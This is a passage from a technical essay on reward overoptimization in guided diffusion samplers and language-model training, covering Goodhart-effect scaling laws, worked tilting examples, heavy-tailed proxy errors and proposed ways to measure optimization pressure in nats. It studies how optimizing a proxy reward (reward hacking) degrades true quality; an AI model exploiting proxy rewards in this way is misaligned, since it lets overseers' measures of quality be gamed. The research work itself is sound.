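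Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell less. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance.

The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the proxy largely determines where gold reward peaks. A KL penalty during training didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It only made training converge earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats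 before the true objective started to fall.

The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, so these curves leave out any further loss from the difference between its ratings and what people want.

### Later replications

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, then optimized in two ways, by best-of-n and by exponential tilting. Exponential tilting is what exact reward guidance would do if those 8,192 answers were the whole base distribution.

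The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M) under both methods, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to M. Growth proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow.

The tilting result is the closest link between these curves and guidance, but each peak is the highest point on a grid of settings, so its height doesn't show how far the gold reward fell afterwards. Tilting a fixed pool also can't produce an answer that the base model didn't write, whereas a guided sampler can leave the region of realistic outputs.

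Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. CFG also lacks a separate guide, but the result suggests that this wouldn't protect it from overoptimization.

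### The same curve from exact guidance

A small example produces the best-of-n formula from guidance alone. Let the base distribution be a standard normal, the proxy reward x, and the true value x − x²/4. For ordinary samples the proxy is good, with a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. As before, exact tilting only moves the mean to λ, so the average true value is λ − (λ² + 1)/4:

| λ | KL (nats) | Average proxy | Average true value | Correlation of proxy and true value |
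|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | −0.25 | −0.94 |

The KL divergence is λ²/2, so λ = √2 d. Substituting this into the gain over the base distribution, λ − λ²/4, gives

$$d\left(\sqrt2-\tfrac12 d\right),$$

which is the best-of-n formula with α = √2 and β = 1/2. The true value peaks at 2 nats and is back where it started at 8.

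The sampler cannot have caused this fall, because with a normal base distribution and a linear reward, even the one-particle estimate analysed by Dandapanthula and Boffi gives the exact guidance term. Their example had a correct reward and a faulty estimate, so each example isolates one of the two causes.

However, the matching formula is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because many smooth curves that rise and fall look roughly quadratic near their peak. The two methods also differ in this example. At 2 nats, best-of-19 has a slightly lower average proxy reward than the tilt but a higher average true value, about 0.92 versus 0.75, because fewer of its samples land far beyond the best point, x = 2.

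The last column of the table reflects a general rule. Write r for the proxy and V for the true value. Differentiating the average of V under the tilted distribution gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_\lambda[V] = \operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(r,V).$$

Under exact tilting, raising λ starts to do harm when the proxy and the true value become negatively correlated among the guided samples. Their correlation among unguided samples determines only the initial slope of the true value with respect to λ.

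*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats training language models on human feedback as exponential tilting. In its economic model, tilting improves outcomes when the learned reward matches true quality, but can amplify errors in the reward when it does not.

### Errors that only waste optimization

An inaccurate proxy does not always cause a fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true value V plus an error E that is independent of V. Then

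$$e^{\lambda(V+E)} = e^{\lambda V}\,e^{\lambda E},$$

so tilting reweights the two parts separately. As long as the tilted distribution exists, V ends up with exactly the distribution it would have had if the guide had measured V perfectly.

The error instead increases the KL divergence needed to reach a given average true value. If V and E are both standard normal, λ = 2 gives an average true value of 2 and an average proxy reward of 4. The KL divergence is 4 nats, 2 of which come from selecting for error. A guide without error would reach an average true value of about 2.8 at the same KL divergence.

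Gao and colleagues derive the same split for a general normal error. The true value rises by a fixed share of any gain in the proxy, so they conclude that independent normal error cannot explain the fall in their gold reward.

A theorem by Aouad and colleagues covers another harmless case. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt. The greatest possible gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is

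$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the most optimization can do is find the best relevant answer among those 2M. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the bound stops growing at 8.7 nats.

In this model, an ideal proxy would equal the average gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy yields, on average, the gold reward it predicts. As the budget grows, this average can level off but cannot fall. A fall therefore requires a proxy that overestimates the gold reward of the outputs that optimization reaches.

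Optimizing a proxy can fail even if its errors average zero at every level of true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true value is standard normal. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true value is below −1 or above 1, and has normal errors with mean zero for the rest. When the proxy reward required for selection is very high, almost all the selected outputs have true values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, and their average true value returns to 0.

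### Heavy-tailed errors

Optimization can also fail when errors are independent, if very large errors are common enough. If the proxy r is heavy-tailed, meaning its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the average of exp(λr) is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted distribution does not exist. Real rewards have a maximum, but rare, very large errors can still cause similar problems.

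Suppose one output in 100,000 has a proxy reward of 1,000 because of an error, while the rest have rewards near zero. Raising the share of those outputs to 1% adds about 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats from the original distribution. The other 99% of outputs hardly change, so the true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed proxy, the average proxy reward can be made arbitrarily high at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so a KL penalty offers little protection in that case.

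They prove a similar result for selection by a threshold, which is closer to how a return target works. Take a standard normal true value and a proxy that overstates it by 10 in one case out of 10,000, independently of the true value. Keeping only the outputs whose proxy reward reaches a minimum gives:

| Minimum proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

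With a minimum proxy score of 3, most of the outputs that pass are good, but with a minimum of 5, nearly all of them are ordinary outputs that pass because of the error. Exact tilting with the same proxy still gives an average true value equal to λ, because the error is independent and bounded. Raising a return target can therefore have a very different effect from raising a guidance scale, even when the proxy has the same flaw.

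El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a compatible result. When the proxy's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the outputs with the highest proxy values. When the errors are normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked light-tailed, and most of the evidence from random text also suggested light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one raised the reward from 0.33 to 2.24, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

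They therefore suspect that heavy tails did not cause the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. They favor the explanation that errors and true value are dependent, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make the output worse. The quadratic example has this kind of error. They tested only language reward models, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

### Sorting the failures of guidance

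Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Most of the failures of guided images and plans fit one of them:

| Kind | Mechanism | Example under guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | A critic chooses a plan whose return it overestimates |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values lie where the usual relationship with the goal fails | The reward for blue produces a flat blue image |
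| Causal | An intervention changes the proxy without the expected change in the goal | A plan includes a win in a gamble that the agent cannot control |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy | A developer tunes a method until a grader rates it highly |

Regressional effects are the independent errors described above. By themselves, they reduce the benefit of optimization but don't reverse it. *Embedded Agency* calls them the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for them.

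Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which extremal effects arise. The proxy can be too simple a model of the goal, omitting terms that matter only at the extremes. Examples are the reward for blue and a preference model that rewards saturation without limit. The relationship between the proxy and the goal can also change at some boundary. For example, a learned value function may still predict a high return for subgoals beyond what a robot can reach.

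Guidance changes the gambling planner's planned outcome but not the odds, so this is a causal case, close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. An image altered to fool a classifier also fits this description. A sampler can produce such an adversarial example without being an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because it has no goals of its own.

Gao and colleagues use the same categories to explain their curves. They attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to regressional effects, which influence α. They attribute most of the eventual fall in gold reward, and most of β, to extremal effects. They did not expect adversarial effects because they considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

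Sampler errors fit none of the four kinds, since they occur even when the objective is exactly right. Calling every failure at high guidance a Goodhart effect would hide this difference, which matters because a better reward model would not fix sampler errors.

### Image rewards and independent graders

Experiments on image models also find that a target reward can rise while other ratings fall. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) is the closest of these to guidance. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the noise used in sampling. The paper optimized an aesthetic score, HPS or PickScore, one at a time, and used the other two as independent measures.

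When the method optimized the aesthetic score, both graders' ratings dropped during the run. Adding a penalty for improbable noise prevented the drop without slowing the optimization much. This suggests that the drop came largely from noise vectors unlike those in ordinary sampling, which would make it an extremal effect.

Other experiments fine-tune the image model. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained every method until its aesthetic score reached about 6, then compared the methods on other metrics. When it pushed the score higher, its own method was largely stable below 7 and then got slightly worse on the other metrics.

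Comparing methods at the same target reward is sensible. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly compared results with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed optimization, but images with comparable rewards had similar defects either way. This agrees with the finding that a KL penalty on language models works like early stopping. The defects depended on the reward. Preference models led to recurring styles and colours, while a reward for placing the right objects often led to missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward kept the objects and improved the overall picture.

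Two more papers attribute overoptimization partly to the reward model's gradients. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) lists brittle gradients as one cause of overoptimization in fine-tuning, alongside a training objective that favours a few modes. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), fine-tuning on HPS v2.1 raised the HPS v2.1 score while other metrics and visual quality fell. Fine-tuning on a version of the reward that was less sensitive to small changes in the image and in the reward model's weights improved all the metrics in the paper's example. This resembles the benefit of using adversarially robust classifiers for guidance.

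These experiments support the comparison with language models, but they change the weights or the noise, so they do not show the effect of changing a guidance scale. Their graders may also share biases with the target reward.

In some of the CFG sweeps described earlier, ratings rise and then fall as the guidance scale increases. Corrected samplers avoided much of that fall.

### Does a generative prior keep optimization realistic?

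In 2022, AI safety researchers debated on an online forum whether diffusion models have this problem, starting with the example of faces. Some participants expected the most face-like image possible to look monstrous, and took this as a warning about optimizing any learned objective. Others replied that diffusion models do not search for such an image.

On the second view, a diffusion model samples from a distribution of realistic images, and guidance selects those that fit the request. More computation during sampling makes the samples more accurate rather than more extreme. A diffusion planner would likewise sample plausible plans that are likely to meet a goal. If the guide is too weak, the model typically produces a realistic output of the wrong kind, such as a convincing picture of a corpse when the user asked for a happy person. The remedy is to keep improving the guide along with the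 generator.

The reply was that classifier guidance does apply optimization pressure, but the base distribution restrains it as a KL penalty would. The outputs stay realistic because the method gives up some quality for typicality. This tradeoff works well for faces, which are common in image data, but poorly for plans if the best plans look unlike anything done before. This side predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard to guide toward a good face.

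Each side is partly right about the mechanism. Raising λ increases the optimization pressure, but adding sampling steps alone does not, because the tilted distribution depends on λ and not on the number of steps.

A calculation shows how much protection the base distribution gives. Suppose 10% of outputs meet the request and get a reward of 1. Another 0.1% are false positives that the guide overrates at 1.5, and the rest get 0. Exact tilting then gives:

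| λ | Meets the request | False positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 67% | 3% | 30% |
| 6 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 12 | 20% | 80% | under 0.1% |

At moderate λ, the rarity of false positives protects the user, as the defenders of diffusion models argued. At λ = 12, the guide's slightly higher scores for false positives outweigh their rarity, even though the sampler is exact. Keeping only the tenth of outputs with the highest rewards, with ties broken at random, would give 99% good outputs. This selection can make an output at most ten times as common as before.

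Now suppose only one output in a million meets the request, and the false positives also get a reward of 1. Tilting never changes the proportions among outputs with equal rewards, so there are about 1,000 false positives for each good output at every λ. This is the critics' case, in which good outputs are so rare under the base distribution that false positives far outnumber them even when the error rate is small.

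Both kinds of failure occur in practice. The archaeologist without a brush was a realistic picture that did not match the prompt, while the flat blue image was hardly a picture. The gambling planner fits the defenders' description especially well, because each winning trajectory is realistic but the planner is wrong to expect a win.

Retraining the guide has some theoretical support. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who replaces the proxy k times at equal distances during reinforcement learning. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. This offsets part of the fall but does not remove the regressional error in α. Fresh ratings also cannot meet the critics' further objection that even careful human raters may approve of outputs that only look good, and that stronger optimization is more likely to produce them.

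The prediction about faces also depends on what counts as outside the training data. The Decision Diffuser could plan an unrecorded route from A to C because every short piece of the route resembled its training data. An image model trained without human faces would still have been trained on skin, hair and animal eyes. If it could combine them in the same way, good faces would be less rare under its base distribution than their absence from the data suggests.

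## How could optimization power be measured on a real guided sampler?

If a sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the sizes of its guidance steps give an upper limit on the KL divergence between its output and the base distribution. A program can log that limit while it generates images. Ranking guided samples among unguided ones gives another estimate, measured in bits, that works for any sampler. The effective guidance scale takes the least computation, but it can only compare methods on the same model.

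Published KL figures for guided image samplers are hard to find. *Steepest Guidance* proves the formula behind the logged limit, but calls the KL divergence of the finished images "not directly measurable" and uses ImageReward as a proxy for how far the images have moved. ImageReward can miss a collapse onto a few good pictures, because such a collapse raises the KL divergence but not necessarily the rating.

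### Logging the path KL

At each sampling step, the base model draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with standard deviation s in every value. Guidance moves the mean of that Gaussian by a vector δ and leaves the noise alone. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is ‖δ‖²/(2s²), so a push costs more when there is less noise to hide it. The path KL is the sum of these costs over all steps, averaged over many guided runs. It measures how far the whole sequence of noisy images has moved. With very small steps the sum becomes

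$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathbb E\int_0^1 \frac{\|g_t\|^2}{2\,\eta_t^2}\,dt,$$

where g_t is the drift that guidance adds and η_t² is the variance of the fresh noise per unit of time. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same formula and describes the cost as a "guidance budget".

Diffuser, the planner that shifts each step along the gradient of a predicted return J, already computes everything needed to measure its optimization power. Its shift is λΣ∇J and its noise has covariance Σ, so the KL divergence between the guided and unguided steps is ½λ²∇JᵀΣ∇J nats.

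Tiny pushes add up across many dimensions. Suppose guidance moves each of 10,000 values by 0.001, a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation of 0.1. That step adds 0.5 nats of KL divergence. Fifty such steps total 25 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 200 billion samples.

The finished images may have moved much less than that, because different routes can lead to the same image. By the data-processing inequality, ignoring the route cannot increase the KL divergence. The path KL exceeds the output KL by the average divergence between guided and unguided routes to the same finished image. This excess is large if guidance pushes a sample far out early and later steps bring it back. Exact reward guidance has no excess if the noise schedule makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise, because it then multiplies the probability of every route by exp(λr)/Z, which depends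 only on the finished sample.

For one kind of guidance, the path KL follows from the reward alone. *Steepest Guidance* uses the gradient of the average reward of the finished samples that could still emerge, and proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\times\text{gain in average reward}.$$

The one-particle plug-in estimate has the same gradient on average, so the identity also holds for it if the steps are small and each guess is a true draw from the possible finished samples. On FLUX.1, steepest guidance raised the average ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66 for a prompt about a golden-yellow lion. If those conditions held, this increase would imply a path KL of about 0.8λ nats, or 8 nats at λ = 10. The real figure may differ because the method approximates the draws.

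Many image samplers add noise only at the start, so the formula divides by zero and the KL has to be computed from densities instead. The density of a guided image depends on the density of its starting noise and how much the guided flow stretched or squeezed volume along the way. The base model's density for the same image can be computed by running the unguided flow backwards from the image to noise and tracking volume again. The output KL is the average, over guided images, of the logarithm of the guided density divided by the base density.

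This takes much more computation, including second derivatives of the reward when the guidance is a gradient. It also relies on the base model's density for images the model would almost never produce, where the density estimate is probably least accurate. Switching to a stochastic sampler is easier, but it can change the output.

### Ranking against unguided samples

One can measure a guided image's rank by generating N unguided images for the same prompt, scoring them all with the guide, and counting how many score at least as high as the guided image. If c of them do, the guided image reflects log₂(N/c) bits of optimization.

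With 1,000 unguided images, the method can measure up to about 10 bits, which corresponds to a single match and is therefore an unreliable estimate. If none of the images match, the true share of matching images could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, so we can safely conclude only that guidance applied more than 8.4 bits.

Each further bit doubles the number of images needed. Dandapanthula and Boffi needed less than 1.5 minutes on one GPU per FLUX.1 image. At that upper limit, generating 1,000 images for one prompt takes 25 hours, and generating the 33,000 needed for 15 bits takes 34 days.

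Ranking needs no access to the sampler's internals, so it also works for deterministic samplers. But it misses any loss of variety that leaves the ratings unchanged. With CFG, the user must also choose a rating, such as the CLIP score, and the result measures optimization for that rating.

### What the effective guidance scale adds

The effective guidance scale expresses the strength of another method's guidance as a multiple of ordinary CFG's. It applies even to methods that alter the noisy image directly. For these, *Guidance Matters* uses the images before and after a step to calculate the noise prediction that would have produced the same change.

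This guidance scale, like any other, has no fixed relation to bits of optimization. The paper's final formula also divides one length by another, which loses the sign, so a push away from the prompt would count as positive guidance. The dot-product form given earlier keeps the sign.

Path KL can supply the missing unit if the sampler is stochastic. Suppose step k multiplies the noise prediction by a factor c_k and adds noise with standard deviation s_k. Raising the CFG scale from 1 to w then costs

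$$\frac{(w-1)^2\,c_k^2\,\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2}{2\,s_k^2}\ \text{nats},$$

where Δε is the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. If Δε stayed the same, going from w = 2 to w = 5 would multiply the cost by 16. In practice Δε changes as guidance moves the sample, so a program has to log it during the run.

### One setting, three amounts of pressure

If the base distribution has mean 0 and variance 1 and the reward is −(x − 1)², unguided samples have an average reward of −2. For λ = 1, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give the output of exact tilting and of the deterministic one-particle sampler.

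We can also solve a stochastic version of the one-particle sampler. Let m be the expected finished sample given the current noisy one, and let τ be the variance m would have accumulated so far without guidance, so that τ rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. Guidance pulls m toward the optimum at rate 2(1 − m) per unit of τ, while noise spreads it out. The finished samples then have mean 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86 and variance (1 − e⁻⁴)/4 ≈ 0.25.

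| Sampler at λ = 1 | Average reward | Output KL (nats) | Path KL (nats) | Rank of the median sample (bits) | Best reward possible at that output KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.2 | −0.44 |
| One particle, stochastic | −0.26 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 2.6 | −0.25 |
| One particle, deterministic | −0.14 | 1.15 | undefined | 3.0 | −0.10 |

The deterministic one-particle sampler produces 2.6 times as much KL divergence as exact tilting at the same nominal λ. Some of that divergence is wasted, since exact tilting with the same 1.15 nats, at λ of about 4.9, would reach an average reward of −0.10 instead of −0.14. Measuring by rank gives the same order of samplers but smaller differences. An unguided median sample would score 1 bit on this measure.

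The stochastic sampler also confirms the identity from *Steepest Guidance*. Its average reward rises by 1.74, and half of that is 0.87 nats.

Estimating the path KL from the squared length of the logged guidance would give too high a figure, because a one-particle sampler makes a random guess at each step and the squared length includes the variance of that guess. In this example the estimate would be 1.87 nats, more than twice the true path KL. It would still be a valid upper limit, but a looser one. Drawing two independent guesses per step and taking the dot product of their guidance vectors removes the excess on average, because their random errors are unrelated.

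### A proposed sign of sampler error

A large KL divergence with little gain in reward could be a sign of sampler error. This is a proposal, not an established test for guidance, but it has a precedent in language models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence and checks how close existing methods come.

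Their calculation needs only unguided samples. It weights each sample by exp(λr), divides by the total weight, and uses the weighted average reward to estimate what exact tilting would achieve at that λ. The same weights give the corresponding KL divergence through the earlier formula λm − log Z. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the whole frontier. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, although strong optimization needs more. With N samples, the estimated KL divergence cannot exceed log N, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

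On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n stayed close to the frontier for n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well below it at every KL divergence tested. Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret the gap as reward that PPO and GRPO could have gained at the same KL divergence.

For a guided sampler with output q, we can measure the same gap in nats. Let λ′ be the value at which exact tilting has the same average reward as q. The wasted KL divergence is

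$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\lambda'}\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\lambda'}).$$

The two sides are equal because log(p_λ′/p) depends only on the reward, whose average is the same under both distributions. The waste is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the sampler produces an exact tilt for some λ′. An exact tilt with the same average reward as the deterministic one-particle sampler needs only 0.98 nats, so about a seventh of the sampler's 1.15 nats was waste.

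That sampler's output is 0.405 nats from the exact tilt at λ = 1. Waste accounts for 0.163 nats of this, and the other 0.242 comes from reaching a reward that the exact tilt has at a higher λ. A sampler with no waste could still behave as if the scale were higher than it was set.

A real experiment would usually provide the path KL, which makes the gap look larger. For the stochastic sampler in the table, the waste is 0.02 nats by output KL and 0.19 nats by path KL. Most of the larger figure comes from the sampling paths rather than the finished samples.

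Waste also does not measure sample quality. Best-of-19 wastes about 0.3 of its 2 nats on a normally distributed reward, yet in the earlier example where the true value was x − x²/4, it achieved a higher true value than the tilt at the same KL divergence. Waste does not reveal a bad guide either, because the frontier uses the guide's own ratings. Exact tilting toward blueness would show no waste, even if it produced blue rectangles.

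With a stochastic sampler, one can also check whether the guided runs match the exact tilt at the nominal λ. Each run's logged steps give its probability under the guided sampler relative to the unguided one, and dividing exp(λr) by that ratio gives the run's weight. The weights are all equal if the sampler matches the tilt exactly. If a few runs have most of the total weight, the match is poor. *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from the same mismatch between guided paths and the tilted target, and proposes a sampler based on sequential Monte Carlo, which repeatedly reweights and resamples a population of runs.

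### A proposed experiment

An experiment could test whether these measures distinguish a flawed guide from a flawed sampler. It would use one text-to-image model, perhaps 20 prompts, and a stochastic sampler with all settings fixed except λ. ImageReward could act as the guide, and a preference model trained on different data should grade the images. Because preference models may overrate images made at high guidance scales, people should also compare guided and unguided images for the same prompt at each λ, without knowing which is which.

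The experimenters would first generate 1,000 unguided images per prompt. This pool supplies the ranks, the frontier and a best-of-n reference. An OpenAI article describes how to compute the reference efficiently by averaging over every possible group of n images in the pool instead of drawing separate groups. With four images and n = 2, the top-rated image wins three of the six pairs, the next wins two and the third wins one, so their grades get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

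The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n should be accurate here. Beirami and colleagues prove that, if no two outputs have the same reward, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. Even if the most likely image had a probability as high as one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 would be at most about 0.002 nats.

The reference covers a limited range, though. Best-of-1,000 corresponds to 5.9 nats, but the estimate there depends on a single image. The estimate at n = 100, or 3.6 nats, uses many more images. Strong guidance may well exceed both values, and then the path KL is the only measure available.

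Next comes the sweep, with eight values of λ and 100 images per prompt at each. Together with the pool, this makes 36,000 images, or at most 900 GPU-hours at the FLUX.1 speed above. One graph would plot the guide's rating against KL divergence, next to the frontier. Another would plot human preference against KL divergence, next to best-of-n. The possible results suggest different causes:

| Guide's rating | Human preference | Likely cause |
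|---|---|---|
| Close to the frontier | Keeps rising | No serious fault at this pressure |
| Close to the frontier | Falls | The guide is a poor proxy |
| Well below the frontier | Falls here but not under best-of-n | The sampler |
| Well below the frontier | Falls here and under best-of-n | The guide, and probably the sampler too |

The third row is the least certain. Errors in the guide could still partly cause a fall that appears only under guidance, because guidance can reach images that best-of-n would never find and that the guide scores far too highly.

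Repeating the measurement with reward damping would test whether the gap between the guide's rating and the frontier is a useful sign of sampler error. Damping changes the sampler but not the guide, so it should narrow the gap at the same KL divergence. If damping improves the images without narrowing the gap, the gap is not a useful sign.

The experimenters would then change the guide, for instance from ImageReward to PickScore, and repeat the sweep. If KL divergence is a good common unit, the two human preference curves should match more closely when plotted against KL divergence than against λ. They probably won't match completely, since Gao and colleagues found that in language models the proxy largely determines where true reward peaks. If preference peaked at 3 nats with one guide and at 12 with the other, a KL budget tuned on the first would be of little use for the second. Proxies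 of known quality, such as reward models trained on different amounts of data from one gold model, would help explain any difference.

### What the measure would leave out

KL divergence and rank measure movement away from a base distribution, not the quality of that distribution. A strong image model may produce a better picture with no guidance than a weak one does when guidance moves it 10 nats from its base distribution. Likewise, a planner's output can be harmful or impressive even when its measured optimization power is low.

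The figures also don't include optimization outside the sampling run. If a developer tries many prompts, samplers and schedules and keeps the combination with the highest ratings, that search adds optimization pressure that the path KL of the final run doesn't measure.

Even within guidance, equal amounts of KL divergence can have different effects. A divergence of ten nats could reflect better composition, stronger colours or a pattern that affects only the guide's output, and distinguishing these requires the grader and the human comparisons.

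We also can't infer from a high figure that a system has goals. A short script that just sorts 1,000 images by rating and keeps the top one applies about 10 bits of optimization. To test whether a system pursues an objective, we would have to change its circumstances and see whether it finds another way to the same result. A guided sampler with its guide switched off just goes back to sampling from the base distribution.
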